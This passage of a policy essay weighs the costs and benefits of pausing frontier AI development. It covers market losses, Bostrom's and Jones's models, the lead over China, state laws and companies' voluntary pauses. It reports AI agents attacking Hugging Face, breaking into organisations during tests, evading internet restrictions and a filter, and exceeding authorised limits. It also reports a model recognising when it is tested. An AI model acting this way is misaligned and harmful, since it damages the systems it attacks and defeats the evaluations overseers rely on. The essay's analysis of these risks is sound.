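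The length of the pause made little difference. A one-year pause reduced the index by 27.5 per cent and a four-year pause by 29.6 per cent. In every version, regulation continues to hold back AI after the pause, so much of the loss comes from expectations about the 2030s. Investors might lose much less if they were confident development would return to full speed.

The size of the loss also depends on how much growth investors would otherwise have expected. McCluskey's ranking of who would lose most is more believable than his totals. Without a pause, his model projects that annual AI revenue will pass $200 trillion in 2040, more than the whole world now produces in a year. The program's output also includes an implied loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, more than ten times the $72 trillion he assumes the entire index is worth.

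Other people would gain part of what investors lost. McCluskey expects computing power to become cheaper once companies use less of it for training, which would help anyone running an existing model. He also expects voters who worry about their jobs to support a strong pause.

A pause would hurt companies that do little besides develop frontier AI far more than the ozone treaty hurt DuPont, which had many other products to sell. This is entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's sense, so those few companies would probably lobby hard against a pause. McCluskey predicts "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause".

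But not all developers oppose slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down, according to the ChinaTalk podcast *ModelTalk*. He may simply believe the danger is real. His company would also lose much less from a slowdown that bound its competitors too than from one it made alone, just as DuPont preferred a treaty to a purely American law.

### Lives lost while waiting

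In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the strongest argument that delay would harm the public. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. Bostrom thinks it could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year.

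His simplest model considers only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeded, and everyone then had the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it increases life expectancy if

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,**

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent (1 − 40 ÷ 60).

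This model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. In a second model, Bostrom lets people wait while researchers make it safer. The best delay, in years, is

**t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁) ].**

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if people launch it today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should not wait at all. The table gives the formula's results for a few combinations.

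| Risk today | Research cuts risk by 2% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, people die while waiting and the risk barely falls. If research is fast, a short delay is enough.

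In the model, the best time to launch can also come when the risk is still at a level many people would find shocking. If research cuts the chance of killing everyone by 10 per cent a year, the best time is as soon as that chance has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of research would reduce it by about two percentage points, but deaths from other causes during that year would cancel out the gain. Bostrom found that people should usually wait somewhat longer if they care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble with their lives.

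He favours moving quickly until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing before they deploy it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest just after that system exists, because researchers could learn much more from it than from its weaker predecessors. The best pause at that stage often lasts months or a few years. Collingridge's dilemma makes this timing seem more worrying, because developers would not get the most useful knowledge until they had invested the most and had the most to gain from going ahead.

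Delay would harm some people more than others. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose or may not live to see a later one. Young and healthy people have more time to wait for a safer system.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less cautious countries or to the military. Computing power might accumulate and cause a sudden leap when the pause ended, or a temporary pause might become permanent. Many of these are reasons to doubt that a pause would reduce the danger, so they lower *e*, the share of the risk removed, in the test *p* × *H* × *e* > *C*, rather than raising *C*. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

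In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay of a few years would prevent hardly any. This omission largely explains why the two papers reach different conclusions. Bostrom acknowledges it and leaves future people for later work, but Haggstrom thinks he is giving himself a way to make a case for rushing ahead without taking responsibility for it. Bostrom also notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could in theory be best for a society that counts future people equally.

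Haggstrom also doubts that living people want the policy that comes out best in Bostrom's model. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. In his view, nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's calculation of what would maximise life expectancy doesn't establish that anyone has the right to take the gamble on other people's behalf.

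Even without counting future generations, the argument is much weaker against a short pause than against a permanent ban. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which is far more than Bostrom claims. A one-year delay would then lead to 62 million preventable deaths, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The pause would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. New treatments would in fact take years to reach everyone, so a smaller reduction would be enough.

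The number of lives lost to a delay also depends on whether doctors could match superintelligence's medical results with less dangerous AI, or without AI. If they could, people could wait longer for superintelligence with little loss of life. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They could then delay superintelligence for 50 years with less additional risk of death than a ten-year delay would bring today.

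### What removing the risk would be worth

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, supplies the best numerical case that a high cost could be worth paying. American government agencies value each death they prevent at about $10 million. The idea behind such figures is that if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Applying the same value to a 1 per cent chance of death from AI gives

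**1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person.**

That $100,000 is more than America's annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. People can be willing to pay more than a year's income because they are protecting all their remaining years. Spread over two decades, it is $5,000 a year, or just under 6 per cent of GDP per person. Jones gives a rounded figure of 5 per cent of GDP a year. The calculation places no value on future generations, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that Haggstrom and Bostrom disagree about.

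A 1 per cent risk is also lower than many AI researchers estimate. Jones cites a survey led by Katja Grace of more than 2,500 researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. These estimates are opinions, but even a much lower figure would justify considerable spending.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans reduced their economic activity to avoid infection, and the country lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP. He suggests that if people gave up that much to limit a 0.3 per cent risk, a similar effort against a risk at least as large might be worthwhile.

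He acknowledges that the pandemic was relatively short and that nobody can be sure 4 per cent was the right amount. He and two colleagues had earlier estimated that society would be willing to pay 28 per cent of GDP to avoid Covid deaths altogether, assuming a somewhat higher death rate. The comparison has another weakness for judging rules made before harm appears. People stayed at home when the disease was already killing others, and they knew that avoiding contact would reduce their own risk. With AI, they would have to make the sacrifice before the harm appeared, without knowing how much protection it would give them.

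Jones deals with this by including the effectiveness of spending in his model. To a first approximation, the best share of GDP to spend, *s*, satisfies

**s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.**

He starts with deliberately cautious numbers. An effectiveness of 0.01 means that increasing spending by 1 per cent reduces the risk by a hundredth of 1 per cent of its current level. A life valued at $10 million equals about 180 years of average consumption. With a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent, so society should spend a little under 2 per cent of GDP.

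In the main case of his full model, the best level of spending is higher, at 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. This case assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable part. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the best level would be zero. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

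Someone who would pay $100,000 to remove a risk might not pay that much for a pause. Jones assumes that developers build AI anyway and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. A pause would instead reduce economic growth directly, and it would lower the risk only if people used the time well, for example by finding better ways to control AI or preparing governments for its effects. If development resumed a year later without such progress, the pause would mostly have postponed the danger.

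McCluskey's figures can be used to estimate how much a pause would have to reduce the risk of death to be worth its cost. His one-year stock market loss of $12.7 trillion is about $37,000 for each American. If a life is valued at $10 million, that cost would be justified if the pause cut each American's chance of death by 0.37 percentage points. A pause would therefore have to remove more than a third of a 1 per cent risk, but only about a fourteenth of a 5 per cent risk. This is only an illustration, because the stock market loss leaves out what the public would give up and includes losses to foreign shareholders.

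Jones's earlier work can also support the opposite conclusion. In a 2024 paper, he asked how much risk people should accept if AI raised growth to 10 per cent a year, and found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Like Bostrom, he found that the answer depends greatly on whether AI will help people live longer, and neither of them can establish that it will.

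### Ground lost to China

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, drew a stricter conclusion. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

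The president also rejected the calls to slow down. In September 2026, Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* that he opposed other guardrails, and ChinaTalk's podcast describes him as calling the whole thing a conspiracy. The podcast's guests also discussed Sacks's response to Amodei, considering whether product liability could work instead and what cancer cures and software projects would be lost in an 18-month pause. Missed cures would harm patients everywhere, whereas losing the lead would mainly harm the United States and its allies, so evidence about China can address only part of the objection.

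In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down. Its author estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers. He calls following them this way "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind the leader.

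The estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through *distillation*, training their models on the outputs of American ones. They can also copy published techniques, steal secrets, and buy training data that has become cheaper since American companies first used it.

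One way to slow AI development would be to restrict how much computing power American developers use, or how far they let AI automate their research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would then lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability requires several times more computing power than the last. As a simplified example, a 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings. If those doublings together give American developers a 13-month lead, each accounts for a little over three months. Giving up half of their computing power would therefore shorten the lead by about three months, rather than by half.

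Developers could also build models at the usual speed but keep them private for longer while they test them. If they held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. This would delay the public's access to better AI without slowing the growth of its capabilities, so it would address only some of the dangers that lead people to propose a pause.

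The analysis has several weaknesses. Evidence about distillation is scarce, and the estimate of what drafting is worth exceeds the institute's because of the author's own judgement. American developers have also begun to block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have reduced the data others can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures work, the American lead should grow even without a slowdown, but holding models back would then deprive Chinese developers of less. Programming may be the hardest skill to protect, because customers can see the code and the steps a model takes even when its developer hides the reasoning.

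ChinaTalk expects slower American developers to lose revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese companies. A customer who can't buy a better American model may keep using the current one. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, and most let people download their best models for free.

New American restrictions on chips could give the United States more room to slow AI development. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their AI computing power by remote access to foreign data centres and another fifth from smuggled chips. The president of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, admitted that the restrictions will slow the training of its models. But large companies have stockpiled chips, and Chinese chipmakers are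 trying to replace the foreign supply, so a lead that depends on the restrictions may not last.

A larger lead over China might not change American policy. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing persists because people treat China's ambitions and its strengths in other areas as signs that it is about to take the lead. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) similarly argues that the idea of a race oversimplifies the two countries' aims, and that the United States leads in the most sophisticated models while China leads in physical uses of AI. If Qian is right, slowing down could still seem risky however large the measured lead became.

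An agreement with China would reduce the competitive loss more directly. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were about equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, both could temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. Each would lose much less of its competitive position than if it stopped alone, as long as it could tell whether the other was cheating.

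## Cheaper precautions and possible substitutes in AI

Governments have so far asked frontier AI developers for much less than a slowdown. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models, but none limits how fast or how far a company may train a model. The laws mainly require companies to explain how they manage risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires outside checks.

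### What the rules require

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The act is anticipatory because it targets disasters that AI has not yet caused. These include incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*. A developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, which neither California nor New York requires, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* (2026) reports that developers must disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if somebody is in imminent danger.

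Legislators eased the bill's demands on companies before passing it. The radio station Rewind 93.5 reports that amendments clarified what auditors should examine, protected companies' confidential information and ruled out private lawsuits, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic. The law takes effect in January 2027, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits do not apply until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue.

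A hypothetical example shows how much less an audit could cost than a slowdown. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in enough to pay for a $5 million audit in a little over two hours. If it delayed its next model by six weeks and lost 5 per cent of its revenue over that period, the delay would cost about $115 million, or 23 times as much as the audit.

When the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in 2021, it predicted that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together these costs are 5 to 9 per cent of the price. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. The forecast does not cover what frontier developers would pay, because legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later.

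The table compares the rules in force or on the way with those that people have only proposed.

| Requirement | What a company gives up | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans and report incidents | Staff time and some secrecy | Enacted in California, New York and Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor | Fees and access to confidential information | Law in Illinois from 2028; voluntary for six companies elsewhere |
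| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one | Months of faster research | Proposed by Amodei |
| Meet safety thresholds before training or deploying a more capable model | Anything from days to years | Proposed by Amodei |
| Pause advanced development until federal rules exist, and never build superintelligence | Most of the expected benefit of better AI | Bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 |

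Only the cheapest requirements have become law, as we would expect if safety rules come early only when precaution is cheap. The companies' requests also fit this explanation. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular risk reports and independent evaluation, and OpenAI proposed writing existing state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers risk transparency, audits and incident reports (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In November its sponsors were rewriting it so that states could keep stricter rules.

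Disclosure rules may come before limits for reasons other than cost. A legislature that wants to limit dangerous training first has to find out which training is dangerous, so it makes sense to start with disclosure even if limits would be affordable. Colorado's AI law is better evidence for the role of cost. In 2024 the state passed a broad law on AI that helps make important decisions about people, then repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the replacement drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, the risk management programmes and the annual impact assessments. It keeps duties to notify people, explain adverse decisions and offer human review. The state was facing lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department at the time, so organised opposition may have mattered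 as much as the total burden.

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make the promises easier to check, but they don't require any company to slow down.

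Federal officials have nevertheless imposed some expensive restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Officials acted on what the models could do, without waiting for anyone to misuse them, and the companies lost sales. This is the best evidence against the claim that American authorities take only cheap precautions with AI. But the officials used discretion rather than a general rule, and they held back products for weeks without limiting training.

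Cheap rules may also do little to reduce risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports audits and risk reports but doubts that anyone has worked out how to make them effective. A company could meet the requirements with a report that revealed little. Such a rule has a low *C* but also a low *e* in the test *p* × *H* × *e* > *C*, so its low cost alone does not make it worth having.

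### Pauses that companies chose

Companies have voluntarily taken more burdensome precautions, mostly after something went wrong. Several concern *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks in a simulated environment and developers reward its successes. Anthropic's delay in November affects *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

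| Step in 2026 | What came before it |
|---|---|
| August: OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| August: OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run until the 28th | The same attack, and signs that its model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking |
| August: Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
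| September: OpenAI pauses other training and use of its most capable models that involves tools | An agent in training evaded internet restrictions |
| September: OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| November: Anthropic delays pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

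Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, links the August pause to the attack. 80,000 Hours (2026), in a podcast on slowing AI, says the largest run was delayed because of Astra's hacking ability. Both probably contributed. Press Trust of India traces the September pause to an agent that got past a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

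Whether these steps were anticipatory depends on the harm in question. The August pauses and the September training pause came after the unauthorised hacking, but they were early as protection against a catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could have done enormous harm. The designers of containment buildings had the same kind of warning from early reactor accidents. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from the public is closer to a true anticipatory step, because the problem appeared in internal tests.

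Anthropic's delay in November is the clearest case. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei noted that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a considerable part of a lead. However, the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier that month.

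These measures are not yet rules. Amodei calls them experiments, and Anthropic can end them whenever it likes. The company had already withdrawn a stronger promise. Until February 2026, its safety policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In 2025, OpenAI added a similar exception to its own policy, allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

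Anthropic's two decisions are easier to reconcile if we compare how much the company could have lost from each precaution. The old pledge was open-ended because nobody knew how long adequate safeguards would take, so a company that kept it could have fallen permanently behind. Managers can estimate in advance what they would lose from a six-week delay, and they can choose whether to extend it.

### Three possible substitutes

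CFC substitutes succeeded where they served the same purpose, added little to the price of the finished product and gave established producers something to sell. The table applies these conditions to three alternatives to more capable general-purpose AI.

| | Same use? | Tolerable price? | Profit for today's leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wider use of existing models** | Yes for current tasks, but not for breakthroughs beyond their ability | Yes, because companies have already paid to train them | Yes, if rivals also hold back |
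| **Narrow systems** | Yes for some well-defined tasks | Often cheap to run, but developers need data and training for each task | Less certain, as specialists could compete |
| **Scientist AI** | Answering questions and checking other systems, but not acting for the user | Unknown at the scale of frontier models | No proven market |

Existing models come closest to meeting all three conditions. 80,000 Hours argues that businesses and researchers are nowhere near making full use of these models, which could transform science, medicine and the economy even if developers built nothing more powerful. They are already on sale, so companies could earn more from them without another expensive training run. But a company that stopped there alone would lose customers to any rival that kept going, so this substitute needs a rule covering all the leading developers. Holding development at today's level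 would prevent new dangers but would not remove those of existing systems, which include the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

A narrow system does one kind of task. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind developed to predict the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists although it cannot hold a conversation or operate a computer. A hospital that wants to find tumours in scans may not need a model that can also write software. But much of the demand for frontier AI comes from its generality. A company that wants one assistant to read documents, write code and deal with whatever else comes up would need many narrow systems and someone to connect them. Narrow systems are not always safe either, because a tool that designs useful proteins might also help someone design harmful ones.

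The third candidate changes how AI works. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They think the danger comes largely from *agents*, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, and they want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without having goals. One part would generate theories to account for the available data. Another would answer questions by combining the theories, giving more weight to those that fit the data better:

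**P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data).**

Because the sum covers all the theories under consideration, the system would report its uncertainty instead of relying on one theory that might be wrong. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using it to speed up research and to check the actions that agents propose. In an invented example, an agent proposes a change to a hospital's software. Under one theory, which has a 90 per cent probability, the chance of serious harm is 0.1 per cent. Under another, which has a 10 per cent probability, it is 20 per cent. The combined chance is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1 per cent. A system that blocked anything above 1 per cent would stop the change, even though the risk under the more probable theory is well below that limit.

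As a checker, Scientist AI would make agents safer but would not replace them, so it resembles a filter more than a new coolant. As a replacement, it fails the first condition for many paying customers, who want software that completes work. Developers have also come to depend on that work. 80,000 Hours reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Turning a question-answering system into an agent would also be much easier than turning a refrigerator's new coolant back into a CFC. Somebody could do it by repeatedly asking the system which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers.

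DuPont expected to profit from substitutes once a treaty had closed the market to the old product. Scientist AI would need a similar change. If governments restricted highly capable agents, a company that offered most of the same scientific benefits without such an agent would have a market, and established developers would have a reason to invest. Without a restriction, established developers have little reason to give up the product their customers are buying.

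### Could a safety requirement force better technology?

One way to create that market would be to require developers to present a *safety case* before training or deploying a more capable model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. 80,000 Hours compares a related idea, safety checkpoints, to making builders prove that a skyscraper is sound before they add more floors. Developers would have to stop only until they could prove their model safe, so those with proof ready would lose almost no time. One version of an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would legally require developers to test their models and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

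This would be technology forcing, because nobody can currently make a convincing safety case for a very powerful agent. The requirement would reward whoever found a way to control such an agent, or built a different kind of system, like Scientist AI, whose safety might be easier to establish. Congress did something similar in 1970 when it required cleaner cars before carmakers had working catalytic converters.

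Engineers could measure the carbon monoxide from a car's exhaust in grams per mile, so everyone knew what success would look like, but AI developers have no equivalent measure. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably judge how dangerous a model might become, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). They fear that companies would carry on as before with official approval.

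Tests are especially hard to trust when a model can recognise them. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a test catches a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time if the model doesn't recognise it. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well, the chance of catching it falls to 45 per cent. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous would be

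**(0.2 × 0.55) ÷ (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8) = 12%.**

A test that the model never recognised would have reduced the chance to about 2 per cent. Repeating the test might not help much, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why passing a required safety test would prove less for today's AI models than passing a required emissions test does for cars.

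A strict regulator could refuse approval until the tests improve. The requirement would then work as a pause of unknown length, much as requiring P4 laboratories for all recombinant DNA research would have stopped most of it. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone may consider that the right result, since it puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it. But it would no longer be a cheap precaution, and legislators would face all the objections to a pause. A lenient regulator would avoid a pause by accepting weak evidence. The 1970 law on car exhaust allowed at most one extra year, but nobody can yet say whether a year would be enough for AI.

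Governments could make cheaper AI precautions more likely by funding safety research as well as requiring developers to use the results. NIH did both when it funded the development of the weakened bacteria that its guidelines called for.

### Does waiting make a pause more expensive?

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) argues that it would be a mistake to wait until AI is closer to human ability before pausing, as many people would prefer. Human-level AI would be extremely valuable, so the incentive to continue and the lobbying against a pause would be much stronger. A pause would also be harder to enforce. If building advanced AI needs a large team of experts, inspectors know roughly where to look, but one person with a capable model might be able to do the work in secret.

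A company that pauses alone will also fall further behind as AI speeds up research. 80,000 Hours suggests that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its rivals would gain about a month. But if a rival's AI could do research four times as fast as people do now, the same pause would let the rival gain four months of progress at today's rate. The gap could grow further if each improvement made the next one faster. A shortage of computing power could slow this process, since AI researchers need chips for their experiments. But pausing alone would still set a company back more than it does now, so a company willing to do it this year may be unwilling next year.

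Dickens himself offers the counterargument that if AI takes people's jobs, voters may turn against it strongly enough to outweigh the commercial pressure. Public opposition could make a pause politically easier even while its economic cost was rising.

The benefit of a pause may rise too. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act independently or deceive people in any serious way, which would have left researchers little to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The break-even chance of harm is *C* ÷ (*H* × *e*). If the cost of a pause (*C*) doubled while the share of the risk it removed (*e*) tripled, the break-even chance would fall by a third, and the pause would be easier to justify than before. If the cost rose tenfold and the share only tripled,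 the break-even chance would more than triple, and the pause would be much harder to justify. The argument for acting soon therefore depends on whether the cost of a pause is growing faster than the share of the risk it would remove, which neither Dickens nor Amodei measures.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of self-interest

Amodei's September essay proposed *pacing the frontier*, by which he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack could recur with more capable agents. Under his proposal, every frontier developer would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek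 an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever others did. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026), six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had such access by mid-October, though Mowshowitz says the evaluators at the leading companies do not see everything that employees do. Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because it restricts agreements between rivals. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of this law may discourage even clearly beneficial cooperation. Amodei accordingly says that companies will need the government's support.

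He claims that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage. This is plausible for rivalry among the participants, because a delay that binds all of them doesn't change where they stand relative to one another. But the claim leaves out the public, who would still wait longer for the benefits of better AI.

In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also suggested safety thresholds that could block training, and a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before developers could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if disaster were six model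 generations away, waiting 14 days for each would delay it by only 84 days. On the same assumption, the proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

Some critics think the leading companies are asking for rules that would help them. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) argues that a slowdown could head off stricter laws, burden smaller competitors with expensive standards and let developers recoup their spending. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has also warned against companies using safety concerns to build an anti-competitive "moat". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote the first essay. When he announced the delay in November, shortly after the sale, the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, according to Parekh. One morning's trading after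 a volatile first week is weak evidence of investors' views on pacing, but it doesn't suggest that they saw the delay as a heavy loss.

The details of the plan weaken part of the charge. Small companies would escape most of the burden, because the proposed rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. A waiting period on the most capable models would restrain the leaders most and give those behind them time to catch up. Amodei also wants federal law to let states set stricter rules, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. His support for tighter chip export controls is easier to criticise on these grounds, because the controls would hold back Chinese competitors while American companies could still buy chips.

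A selfish motive would not make the plan ineffective. DuPont expected to profit from the ozone treaty, and the treaty still cut CFCs. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value because he thinks people can find flaws in the plan without questioning Amodei's sincerity.

Anthropic's actions in Congress are more informative than its motives. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, agrees with much of the second essay but points out that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it.
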